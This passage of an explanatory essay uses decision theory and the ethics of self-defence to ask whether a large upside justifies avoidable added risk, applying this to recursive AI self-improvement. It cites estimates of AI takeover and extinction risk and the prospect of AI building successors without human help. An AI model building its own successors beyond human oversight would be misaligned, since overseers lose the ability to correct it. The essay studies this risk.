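# Whether a large benefit can justify adding risk that could be avoided

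## What is the question, and what makes a risk avoidable?

Nearly every useful technology carries some risk of harm, and people accept much of that risk because they cannot have the benefit without it. Cars crash and anaesthetics occasionally kill, yet few people would give up either. But a project can also carry risk that contributes little or nothing to its benefits. Whether a large benefit can justify that extra risk is a question for decision theory and ethics. Courts, medical ethics committees and safety regulators have had to answer versions of it, and in 2026 it became part of a public dispute about how companies should develop artificial intelligence.

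A man who smokes cigars accepts a risk of cancer because he enjoys the smoke and can't have it without the risk. That risk may be large. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, mentions evidence that smokers run as high as a 50% chance of shortening their lives. Suppose somebody rolls a little uranium into the cigar, which makes it more dangerous but doesn't change how it tastes or burns. The pleasure of smoking, however great, seems a poor reason to add the uranium, since the smoker could have had all of that pleasure without it.

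Applied to AI, the comparison is that recursive self-improvement is to AI what uranium is to the cigar. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the term in its fullest form in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026): an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human help. If the comparison holds, people could get what they want from AI while human engineers kept designing each new system, and recursive self-improvement would add only danger.

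People who work on AI disagree sharply about this. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls the autonomous version "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", while technology executives hold out the promise of advances in science and medicine. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, offers a rival comparison, likening the use of AI to build better AI to Iron Age smiths' use of iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it. Without iron tools, a smith would make less iron, and of worse quality, whereas a cigar loses nothing when the uranium is removed.

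### The terms

The *upside* is the value a technology brings if it succeeds. The *baseline risk* is the chance of serious harm on the safest available route to that upside, and an *added risk* is the chance of harm that a particular choice adds to the baseline. "Risk" here means a probability, whereas Hansson points out that professional risk analysts usually mean the probability multiplied by the severity of the harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is a tiny risk in the first sense but a considerable one in the second.

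For the cigar, the upside is the pleasure of smoking it, the baseline risk is the chance of disease from plain tobacco, and the added risk is the risk from the uranium. The *marginal gain* is the benefit that comes from the risky addition rather than from the whole project. The marginal gain from the uranium is zero, even if the upside of the cigar is enormous. This is easy to forget when someone is describing how good the cigar is.

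A part of a project is *separable* if one can leave it out and the rest keeps its benefit. The uranium is separable from the cigar, but the smoke isn't if smoke is what the man wants. If he mainly wants nicotine, he has other ways to get it. Brown University School of Public Health (2023) lists gum, lozenges and patches as aids for people who want to stop smoking, and reports an expert's view that nicotine pouches are, relatively speaking, very safe. Compared with those options, most of the danger in a plain cigar is added risk too. So the baseline depends on how one describes the benefit and which ways of getting it one counts. Someone who wants to defend a risky addition can often describe the benefit so narrowly that only the risky option provides it, for example by saying that the man enjoys *this* cigar. A critic can cheat in the other direction by describing the benefit so loosely that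 a poor substitute seems to provide it.

AI has a baseline risk even without self-improvement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that catastrophe does not require self-improvement, because humans might build dangerous superintelligent systems without AI's help, though in most accounts self-improvement contributes substantially to the danger. Lermen, in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, goes further and argues that AI-run research brings different kinds of risk from human-led research. A defender of the uranium comparison needs a claim like one of these, because self-improvement would be no concern if it did not change the danger. The defender also needs to claim that self-improvement can be separated from the rest of AI development.

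Whether it is separable depends on what the term covers, and usage varies widely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends it to cases where humans still do almost all of the work. Hyperdimensional distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. The essay defends weak recursion but rejects handing AI systems practical control over building their successors, however much progress that would sacrifice. Its position on full autonomy is therefore close to Aguirre's, but the two seem to disagree about whether current work is leading there. Aguirre sees the growing share of research that AI does at Anthropic as moving steadily closer to full autonomy, while the essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion and almost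 none of strong. Even if the two kinds can be separated by definition, it is uncertain whether a company advancing quickly through weak recursion would stop before strong recursion.

### Three kinds of added risk

Some added risks are *gratuitous*, meaning that they bring no benefit. If a toymaker coats a wooden train in lead paint when lead-free paint of the same colour, durability and price is available, the toy is more dangerous and no better. The uranium is another example.

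Other added risks bring speed, savings or private profit. Suppose a delivery driver goes down a residential street at twice the speed limit to deliver a few more parcels before dark. Without speeding, those parcels would still have arrived, a little later. The gain from speeding is real but small compared with the value of having deliveries at all. Most of that gain goes to the driver and his employer, while the people crossing the street bear much of the danger.

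Other risks cannot be removed without losing the benefit. A general anaesthetic carries its own danger, separate from that of the surgery. A hospital could remove that danger by never giving one, but then it could not perform open-heart surgery. If there is no safer way to repair the heart, the danger of the anaesthetic is by definition part of the baseline. It was an added risk only in comparison with an operation that nobody could carry out. So arguing that an addition is indispensable means arguing that its risk belongs in the baseline.

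Much of the dispute about recursive self-improvement is over which of these examples it resembles. The uranium comparison puts it with the lead paint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described something closer to the speeding van. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other than on safety. Defenders see something more like the anaesthetic. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, expects the technology to be massively net beneficial and sees a chance to use self-improvement to make AI development safer. Hyperdimensional holds that safety work would be much harder, perhaps impossible, without AI as a tool. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they may concern different activities. Using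 a model to look for flaws in another model might be indispensable, while letting it redesign its successor overnight might serve only to beat a competitor.

### Avoidable for whom, and at what price?

An *avoidable* risk is one that some available option would remove, whether that option requires giving up nothing or a great deal. A commuter who drives over an icy pass each morning could avoid the risk by taking the train, which adds forty minutes, or by giving up the job. Without the train, the risk would still be avoidable, but only by giving up the job, which few people would do. Calling a risk avoidable therefore doesn't imply that anyone should avoid it. That depends on which options are available and what each would require giving up.

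The options also depend on who is choosing. A dozen haulage firms might bid for the same contracts and keep their drivers on the road without proper rest. If all of them let their drivers sleep, the danger disappears and no firm loses business to another. If only one firm does so, it loses the contract, and another firm's tired driver takes the same load down the same motorway. A firm acting alone can therefore avoid contributing to the danger, but it cannot remove it.

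AI companies describe their position in much these terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. Its backers say that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has also made a stronger claim. NDTV reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, arguing that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate and leave the industry less safe overall. In the haulage case, the equivalent claim would be that a firm that rests its drivers makes the roads less safe. Anthropic's claim might be true, but it is a prediction about what rivals would do, made by a company with a commercial interest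 in the answer. Rivalry between developers needs separate examination.

Some people doubt that even joint action would help. Clune, who works on self-improving AI at a company named Recursive, believes humanity will inevitably build such systems. If he is right, no option removes the risk entirely, and the self-improvement loop's minimum danger becomes part of everyone's baseline. Stuff quotes an Anthropic blog post that takes the opposite view, that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable". In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, urges the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in virtually every field) must arrive. He thinks a good outcome likely requires the whole industry to leave its default path.

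"Inevitable" can mean that no one is able to stop something or that no one will. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, tells the Harvard Gazette that mechanisms for reversing course might exist but that humanity might be collectively unwilling to use them, because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that some would think it immoral to give up. If such mechanisms exist, the risk is avoidable even if people decline to use them. Similarly, a smoker who says he cannot help buying cigarettes that contain uranium could still avoid the added risk if plain ones are on the same counter.

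A risk can also be partly avoidable. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The difference between those two levels is the risk that realistic policy could avoid. His description suggests that this difference is not large, though more drastic options might avoid more of the risk.

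### Adding a risk, leaving one in place, imposing one

Putting uranium into a cigar adds a risk, while selling a plain cigar without a filter that would have made it safer leaves an existing risk in place. Hansson describes an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapse. If she does nothing, she adds no weakness to the bridge, but she still chooses the more dangerous crossing. Many people would judge a colleague more harshly for removing a girder from a sound bridge and giving it the same 50% chance of collapse. A calculation based only on probabilities and outcomes would rate the two choices the same.

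The distinction between adding a risk and leaving one in place can be abused, because people can often redescribe an added risk as one that already existed. Hyperdimensional defends AI systems that find holes in software by saying that the holes already existed and that large states plausibly knew about them. That is a fair point about where the holes came from, but the chance that somebody exploits a hole also depends on how many people can find it. A tool that lets more people find holes adds to that chance, even if it also helps defenders.

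Hansson writes that risks do not simply exist but are taken, run or imposed by people, and that it makes a moral difference whether a man seeking a fortune for himself gambles with his own life or someone else's. The cigar comparison therefore makes the AI companies look better than they should. The smoker mostly endangers himself, and if he knows about the uranium, one might call him a fool and let him smoke. A closer comparison would be a man who smokes the uranium cigar in a crowded railway carriage and cites his own enjoyment as the benefit, because a developer of self-improving AI would endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

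### Expected value

The usual way to weigh a benefit against a risk is to calculate an *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a lifetime of plain cigars is worth 100 units of pleasure to our smoker, a fatal cancer would subtract 1,000, and the chance of the cancer is 5%. (The numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.) He has a 95% chance of ending up with 100 and a 5% chance of ending up with 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the expected value is 95 − 45 = 50. Abstaining brings him zero, so by this standard he does better to smoke.

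Hansson illustrates the standard reason for following such a rule with a case about seat belts. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people will die each year without them, because luck evens out over so many accidents. He adds that this reasoning does not carry over to unique or very rare events, and that nothing could level out an effect as extreme as a nuclear war. The same presumably applies to loss of control over AI. Its probability is also much harder to estimate than that of road accidents. According to NDTV, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, but such an estimate is one person's judgement and is not based on a series of past cases.

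If adding the uranium raises the chance of cancer from 5% to 8% and leaves the pleasure at 100, the expected value becomes 92 − 72 = 20. That is 30 units less than the plain cigar but still above zero, the value of not smoking. A smoker would therefore choose the uranium cigar over no cigar, but not over the plain one.

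## Can the benefit of a whole project pay for a risk that adds nothing to it?

The smoker could have ranked the two cigars without any of those figures, even if he had no idea how likely tobacco is to give him cancer or how much he would mind. The plain cigar leaves him at least as well off as the uranium one whatever happens, and better off if the uranium would give him cancer but the tobacco would not. In decision theory, one option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some, so the plain cigar dominates the uranium one. A dominated option is never the best choice while the option that dominates it is available.

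The same goes for larger projects. Take one with an upside of 100 if it succeeds and a loss of 100, with no upside, if it goes wrong. The baseline risk is 5%. Somebody proposes an addition that raises the risk to 7% and contributes nothing to the upside. (These numbers are as invented as the smoker's.)

| What happens | Chance | Plain version | Version with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline danger causes a failure | 5% | −100 | −100 |
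| Only the added danger would cause a failure | 2% | 100 | −100 |
| Neither danger would cause a failure | 93% | 100 | 100 |

The two versions differ only in the middle row, where the plain one is better by 200. It would still be better there if the chance were one in a billion, or if the upside were a trillion. So we can reject a gratuitous risk without knowing how large the upside is.

The rows should describe facts that the smoker's choice can't alter, such as how his lungs would respond to each substance. If he instead divided the possibilities into "I get cancer" and "I don't", he would find the two cigars equally good in each row and might conclude that the uranium was harmless, even though it makes the cancer row more likely.

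Some additions protect people in some cases and harm them in others. A seat belt occasionally traps a driver in a burning car, so wearing one doesn't dominate going without, even though it is much safer. In such cases, one can compare overall chances instead. An option *stochastically dominates* another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Leaving comfort aside, wearing a seat belt stochastically dominates going without. An addition that prevents one accident for every three it causes, and does nothing else, doesn't stochastically dominate leaving it out.

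### How large the gain has to be

If the addition brings some benefit, dominance no longer rules it out, because the version with the addition is then better in the bottom row. People who propose an addition can nearly always find some benefit. For example, they could say that uranium makes a cigar feel pleasantly heavy. We therefore need to ask how large the marginal gain must be to justify the added risk.

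Call the upside B, the loss L, the baseline risk r, the added risk d and the marginal gain g. Assume that a project that goes wrong delivers none of its benefits, including g. Then the expected values are:

- without the addition: (1 − r)B − rL
- with the addition: (1 − r − d)(B + g) − (r + d)L

Subtracting the value without the addition from the value with it leaves (1 − r − d)g − d(B + L). The addition therefore pays only if

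(1 − r − d)g > d(B + L).

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance that the project survives to deliver it. The right side is the chance that the addition ruins a project that would otherwise have succeeded, multiplied by the total loss if it does. That total includes the benefit people miss out on as well as the harm they suffer, because people who would have had 100 end up with −100.

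In the example, the project is worth 95 − 5 = 90 units without the addition and 93 − 7 = 86 units with it, if the addition brings no gain. To break even, the addition would have to bring a gain of 0.02 × 200 ÷ 0.93, or about 4.3 units.

An expected value of 86 is still high, so the project is worth doing even with the addition included. That doesn't justify the addition, which lowers the expected value from 90 to 86. Treating the project's value as a reason for the addition confuses the total benefit with the marginal gain, a mistake related to what writers on medical research call the "package deal" fallacy.

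People can repeat the mistake many times on the same project. Each further 2 percentage points of useless risk lowers the project's expected value by another 4 units. After 22 such additions, the risk has reached 49% and the expected value has fallen from 90 to 2, which is still positive. Only the 23rd would make it negative, so that the project as a whole looked like a bad idea.

One might expect a larger upside to make an addition easier to justify. If the gain stays fixed, a larger upside makes it harder:

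| Upside | Value without the addition | Value with it, if it brings no gain | Break-even gain | Break-even gain as a share of the upside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 86 | 4.3 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 945 | 923 | 23.7 | 2.37% |
| 10,000 | 9,495 | 9,293 | 217 | 2.17% |

A gain of 10 units would justify the addition to the project worth 100 but not to the one worth 1,000, because the more valuable project has more to lose. Yet the more valuable project more easily passes the mistaken test of whether the whole project has a positive expected value. A project with an upside of 100 passes as long as the total risk stays below 50%, while one with an upside of 1,000 passes until the risk reaches about 91%. So people who judge an addition by the value of the whole project will tolerate more useless risk as the project becomes more valuable, even though the same risk then causes a larger expected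 loss.

The benefit B and the loss L play the same part in the formula. If L were 1,000 and B only 100, the break-even gain would again be 23.7. Most people see that a worse disaster calls for more caution, but an equal increase in the benefit calls for the same extra caution if the disaster would take that benefit away.

Some disasters leave the project's benefit intact. In the earlier calculation, the smoker kept the pleasure of his cigars even if he fell ill, so the expected harm from the uranium was 3% of 1,000, or 30 units, however much he liked smoking. For someone in his position, a larger benefit doesn't change the gain needed to justify the added risk.

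An exception arises when the gain from the addition grows with the upside. Suppose the addition makes the result 3% better. With an upside of 100, it adds 3 units, which is too little, but with an upside of 1,000 it adds 30, which is more than the 23.7 needed. The gain becomes large enough once the upside exceeds about 253. So a large upside can justify an addition that improves the upside by some proportion. An addition that raises the chance of getting the upside works in much the same way, since an extra 3 percentage points of chance are worth more when the upside is larger. Getting the upside earlier can also work this way, depending on how much is lost by waiting.

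Even then, the required share never falls to zero. As B grows, L becomes negligible beside it, but the risk of losing B remains, so the break-even share falls only towards d ÷ (1 − r − d), which in the example is 2 ÷ 93, or about 2.15%. An addition that improved the result by 2% would never be worth the risk, even if the upside were a trillion. Roughly, a 2% chance of losing everything is not worth taking to gain less than 2% more.

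For recursive self-improvement, we can conclude little from the size of AI's upside without estimating how much of it self-improvement would contribute. The advances in science and medicine that technology executives promise are part of B. How much of them belongs in g depends on how much people would still get if human engineers kept designing each new system. Some defenders also expect self-improvement to make AI development safer. If they are right, d is lower and perhaps negative, in which case self-improvement could be worth having even without a larger upside.

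### When the alternative is nothing

Judging the package as a whole is correct if the package is the only thing on offer. Suppose a company offers to build a power station in a town, using a cheap valve that raises the risk of an accident from 5% to 7%. If the town council can only vote yes or no, it has to compare a net benefit of 86 with zero, and should vote yes.

The formula gives the same answer if one compares the project with the council's real alternative, which is doing nothing. Doing nothing has no benefit and no risk, so the entire 100 counts as marginal gain and the entire 7% as added risk. The expected gain is 93 and the expected loss is 7. The same test therefore works for whole projects and for their parts. People who agree on the probabilities and values can still reach opposite conclusions if they compare the project with different alternatives.

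The company, unlike the council, could fit the better valve, so it has to compare 86 with 90, ignoring the price of the valve. It can't use the council's reason for voting yes to defend the cheap valve.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse because common statements of the rule leave out the alternative. Hansson describes the dominant approach in risk analysis as one that accepts imposing a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. He objects that this ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. It also leaves unclear whether to count the benefits of the whole project or only those of the part that adds the risk. The company's power station passes the test as a whole, even with the cheap valve, but the decision to use the cheap valve fails when it is tested separately.

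Hansson also notes that decision-makers have to divide their decisions into manageable bundles, and that how they do it can strongly affect what they decide. An authority might give a different priority to protecting workers from radiation depending on whether it grouped the problem with other radiation hazards or with other workplace hazards.

The claim that there is no alternative needs checking, particularly when it comes from the party that would pay for one. The company saves money by using the cheap valve, so it has a reason to say that it will build with that valve or not at all. It may be bluffing, since refusing to build would mean giving up a profitable power station over the price of a valve. The council could ask for the costs, approach another builder, or find out which valves the company has fitted elsewhere.

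Rejecting the offer could lose the project, though. Suppose the company would either come back with the better valve or leave for good. Rejection is then worth 90 multiplied by the chance that the company comes back, while the package with the cheap valve is worth 86. Rejection is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 86 ÷ 90, or about 96%. This is a serious argument for accepting a small avoidable risk rather than endangering a valuable project, but it weakens as the added risk grows. If the cheap valve added 20 percentage points of risk instead of 2, the package would be worth 50, and the council would need to be only about 56% confident that the company would return to justify rejecting it.

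The argument also depends on refusal being final. If the council can ask for the better valve and still accept the cheap one when the company says no, it loses very little by asking. A council that never asks also gives companies a reason to keep offering such packages.

### Weighing bad outcomes more heavily

All of this except the argument from dominance relies on expected value, which Hansson distrusts as a guide to one-off decisions. He imagines a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills fifty people and a one-in-ten chance of an event that kills one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. But when the choice is made only once, nobody knows in advance which option will kill fewer people. If he is right, the break-even figure of 4.3 is a weaker guide than it seems, and other decision rules are worth considering.

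One well-developed alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2017) describes in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*. "Utility" means how much a person values an outcome. Buchak holds that people may rationally differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. Her calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much.

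Buchak's example is a man choosing between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up is certain to give him at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of another 1. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by its chance, which makes the start-up worth 4.01, so he should join it. But suppose he is cautious and squares each chance first, so that 80% counts as 64% and 30% as 9%. The start-up is then worth 3.10 to him, and he takes the dull job. Buchak argues that he is not being irrational.

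The same cautious man can assess the project with the addition. The worst outcome is −100, and the plain version has a 95% chance of beating that by 200. He squares 95% to get 90.25%, so he values the plain version at −100 plus 90.25% of 200, which is 80.5. With the useless addition, the chance is 93%, its square is 86.49%, and the value is about 73. The addition lowers the project's value to him by 7.5 units instead of 4. To break even, it would have to bring a gain of about 8.7, roughly twice the earlier figure.

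A man who likes risk might take square roots instead of squares. He values the plain version at about 94.9 and the version with the added risk at 92.9, and would want a gain of only 2.1. So people with different attitudes to risk should require different gains before accepting the addition, but even he has no reason to accept it without a gain. Buchak requires that the weight a person gives to an improvement never fall as the chance of getting it rises, so lowering the chance of success can't make a project more attractive if nothing else changes.

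Some people, however, might judge every option only by its worst possible outcome, a rule called maximin. The worst outcome of both versions is −100, so a strict follower of maximin would be indifferent between a 5% chance of disaster and a 7% chance. He would also reject both versions if doing nothing were safe. His indifference to the added risk seems a defect in the rule. Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, repairs it by adapting Buchak's theory to allow infinite weights. The resulting rule can incorporate maximin preferences and still respect stochastic dominance, so someone who followed it could be preoccupied with the worst case and still want it to be less likely.

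### Bets that can end the game

A gambler who expects to bet many times has a further reason for caution, since he can't bet later with money he loses now. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, specifies what fraction of his money he should stake on each of a series of favourable bets. According to Ziemba (2016), the Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth, and Kelly showed that this makes his wealth grow fastest in the long run.

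For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the right fraction of one's money to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A gambler offered the odds of the plain project should therefore stake 90% of his money on each round, and his money would grow at a long-run rate of about 64% a round. With the useless addition he should stake 86%, and even with that adjustment his money would grow at only about 55% a round.

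Staking 90% of one's money on a single bet is a lot, and Ziemba lists extremely large bets in favourable short-term situations among the Kelly method's bad properties. But the Kelly bettor keeps some of his money back. If he staked everything each time, he would have a 40% chance of losing it all within ten rounds at the plain project's odds, and a 52% chance with the addition.

*Why Bet Kelly?*, a forum post, argues that the Kelly criterion is approximately right for most people because the value they get from money is roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of their wealth is worth about the same to them. On this view, growing rich as fast as possible is not a reason in itself to follow the criterion. A person for whom every extra pound was worth as much as the last should stake everything on each favourable bet, and accept that he will probably end up with nothing. The criterion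 is therefore not independent proof that one should never bet everything.

The Kelly criterion also works poorly for projects that people can't undertake in part. If failure would destroy everything, any chance of failure makes the expected logarithm of what remains minus infinity. A strict Kelly bettor would therefore reject the project both with and without the added risk, and couldn't use the criterion to determine which version was worse.

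But ruin does end the series, and its effect can be calculated without logarithms. Suppose that a project can be repeated until it fails, and that each success gains 100 while the failure loses 100. At a 5% risk of failure per round, the expected number of successes is 19 and the expected total is 1,800. At 7%, the expected number of successes falls to about 13.3 and the expected total to about 1,229.

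To make up for that, the addition would have to bring 43 units in every round, ten times the 4.3 that was enough for a single project. The earlier formula still holds if the loss from failure includes the later rounds. A failure in the series takes away the 1,800 those rounds would have brought, as well as the 200 lost in the single project, so the required gain is 0.02 × 2,000 ÷ 0.93. People who expect technology to keep bringing large benefits therefore have more reason than pessimists to refuse a useless risk of ruin.

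### Infinite upsides

An infinite benefit might justify a gratuitous risk even if a large finite one can't. A 95% chance of an infinite benefit has infinite expected value, and so does a 93% chance. The two versions of the project then have the same expected value, so the added risk appears to make the project no worse.

Philosophers have examined this kind of reasoning mostly through Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) argues that this conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose you toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected value as trying to believe without tossing it. The same is true of rolling a die and trying to believe only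 on a six. Even if you ignore the question and go for a beer, you have some chance of ending up a believer, so that choice also has infinite expected value.

If every action ties, expected value can no longer guide anyone. Hájek takes this absurd result to show that infinite values can't be used so simply. The same objection applies to defending a risky addition by calling the upside infinite. That argument would support the plain version and having the beer equally well, so it gives no reason to add the risk.

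The natural reply is to compare the probabilities of reaching the infinite good. Hájek discusses a tie-breaking principle of this kind from Schlesinger, under which one should choose the action most likely to achieve it. He finds the principle plausible at first sight but points out that Pascal never appealed to it. Under this principle, a 95% chance is better than a 93% chance, so the addition is again a bad idea.

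Another way to avoid the tie is to use the surreal numbers, as Hájek does. John Conway constructed them, and they include infinite numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. The first of these is written ω, and 0.93ω is smaller than 0.95ω. If the upside is ω, the break-even formula requires a gain of slightly more than 2.15% of ω. That gain is infinite, so no finite benefit could justify the addition.

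Another of Hájek's proposals separates "heavenly" from "earthly" value. We compare options first by their chances of salvation, and consider earthly benefits only if those chances are exactly equal. A cost saving would then never justify even the slightest reduction in the chance of the infinite good. Someone who believes a technology's upside is infinite should therefore be *less* willing to accept an avoidable risk of losing it than someone who thinks the upside is merely large.

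Philosophers disagree about whether any of this rescues Pascal's argument. According to Bartha's summary in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007), Hájek showed that the repaired arguments are philosophically unsatisfying and unfaithful to Pascal. For instance, Pascal thought that nothing could be better than salvation, whereas 2ω is greater than ω. Bartha's own answer uses relative utilities, which express the value of outcomes by comparing them with one another. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* rejects the objection from coins and dice. These disputes matter to Pascal's conclusion but much less to the question of the added risk, because both versions of the project offer the same prize and differ only in the chance of reaching it. A theory of infinite value that gave no reason to prefer the 95% chance would be hard to take seriously.

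Infinite losses cause the same problem. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, a 5% chance of it and a 7% chance both have an expected value of minus infinity, so we again have to compare the probabilities. If the upside and the loss are both infinite, the ordinary calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. But the plain version still has a higher chance of the infinite good and a lower chance of the infinite loss.

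## What does morality require beyond the arithmetic?

The smoker who puts uranium in his own cigar takes on extra risk for no benefit. When the risk falls on other people, they can complain of something worse than a miscalculation, because someone has endangered them needlessly. Philosophers have studied such complaints in the ethics of self-defence, where they ask whether a harm is too great for the good it does and whether it was necessary.

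### Proportionate but unnecessary

An attacker is about to kill ten innocent people. One of them has a gun and can stop him by shooting him in the arm or the leg. Either shot would be equally effective and hurt him the same amount, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses a case like this to separate two conditions on justified force. *Proportionality* requires that averting the threat be important enough to justify the harm, and saving ten lives may well justify some danger to a bystander. *Necessity* requires that no less harmful option would achieve the same good without an unreasonable burden. Shooting at the leg fails this second condition because she could aim at the arm.

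A large benefit can help show that a risk is proportionate, but not that it is necessary. If the town in the earlier example badly needs electricity, a 7% risk of an accident may be proportionate to the benefit of a power station. But 2 of those 7 percentage points come from the cheap valve, and they are unnecessary however badly the town needs electricity, because a station with the better valve would supply just as much.

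Necessity is hard to define. On the usual definition, a defender must not inflict more harm than it takes to avert the threat. Lazar objects that this ignores how likely each option is to work. Suppose a defender can shoot her attacker dead, which gives her a 90% chance of surviving, or disarm him and break his rib, which gives her 50%. Because disarming him could avert the threat, the usual definition would make her settle for the 50% chance, and would do so even if the chance were 10%. If she could instead choose whichever proportionate option is most likely to work, she could kill him to gain 5 percentage points when disarming him gave her an 85% chance.

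Lazar concludes that no threshold or strict order of priority will work. The defender has to compare her options in pairs and ask whether the extra protection one gives justifies the extra harm it risks. In his example, if one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 11 to avert the same 10, the eleventh unit serves no purpose. If the second option instead inflicts 15 units to avert 14, it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more, so it is still unjustified. The uranium cigar resembles the option that inflicts 11. The speeding van may resemble the one that inflicts 15, because speeding does get some parcels delivered sooner.

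The comparison includes burdens on the defender. If disarming the attacker would leave her with a broken arm, she has to ask whether avoiding that injury is important enough to justify killing him. So necessity may require people to bear some burden to remove a risk, but not an unlimited one. Michael Walzer, whom Lazar (2017) calls the most prominent contemporary just war theorist, demands that people who foresee their actions harming others accept burdens themselves to reduce that harm. On that view, a company can't defend an avoidable danger just by saying that it never meant to hurt anyone.

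Even in the law of war, people dispute how much someone should give up to avoid endangering others. Lazar imagines a commander whose task is to kill twenty elite enemy fighters in an apartment block where fifty civilians live. Artillery would probably kill many of the civilians. Snipers would endanger none of them but would let a few fighters escape. Under one provision of the Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol, a commander must choose the objective least dangerous to civilians, but only among objectives that offer a similar military advantage. Lazar objects that this lets any real gain in military advantage outweigh any additional harm to civilians, as long as the harm remains proportionate. He thinks the commander should use the snipers. A company that took only the precautions that required it to give up nothing would be following the rule he criticises.

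Necessity also depends on what a person could have known. Suppose a defender kills her attacker when she could have stopped him by pressing a hidden button that raised a barrier. Lazar holds that she satisfied necessity if nobody could have expected her to know about the button. A power company could make the same claim if a better valve existed but it had no way of discovering it. The claim would be weaker if the company had never looked for one, though Lazar leaves open what counts as available evidence.

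In one respect, self-defence is too lenient a model for risky technology. The defender may give less weight to the attacker's interests than to her own, because he poses an unjustified threat. The people who live near the power station are bystanders who have threatened nobody, and Lazar gives harm to bystanders more weight than harm to attackers. Someone who endangers bystanders should therefore need a stronger justification than the defender needs for harming her attacker.

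### Is this the marginal comparison under another name?

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by the value of their outcomes, might reply that Lazar has only restated the break-even formula, since both compare extra harm with extra benefit. That reply is correct when the risk is gratuitous. Lazar himself writes that inflicting suffering for no reason is obviously wrong on any moral framework, including consequentialism, so rejecting the uranium doesn't require a separate principle of necessity.

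The difference appears when added risk brings some benefit. Suppose the cheap valve saves the power company 5 units, a little more than the break-even gain of 4.3. Assume the company keeps the saving only if there is no accident, and the town receives all the other benefits and suffers all the harm. The valve then lowers the project's expected value to the town from 90 to 86 and brings the company an expected 4.65. The total rises by 0.65, so the cheap valve scores higher on the formula, even though the company gains by making the town less safe.

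Lazar's comparison can give a different answer because he weighs harms according to who suffers them. If the town's loss counted a fifth more than the company's gain, it would be 4.8 and the valve would fail the test. The consequentialist could put the same weight into the formula and get the same result. But the weight has to come from a view about who may endanger whom, which an unweighted total can't provide. So the reply is right about the form of the comparison but doesn't settle what should go into it.

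Hansson gives a harder case. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only person able to repair the leak, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. Or he can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he sends the repairman and 10 if he releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Ten expected deaths seem a lot to accept to avoid that unfairness, and many people would choose the option with fewer expected deaths. Even so, we can't work out from those two numbers whether the manager may order the man in or should only ask him to volunteer.

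Consequentialism, in its usual form, also requires people to choose the option with the best outcome. Most people think morality is less demanding, and that we may sometimes refuse to help when helping would require a large sacrifice. But if a company may refuse to build a power station at all, it is less obvious why it must not build a slightly dangerous one.

### Better than nothing and still wrong

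The company could argue that the town is better off with the power station, even with its cheap valve, than with none. Since the company had no duty to build one, it could say that building something better than nothing was not wrong.

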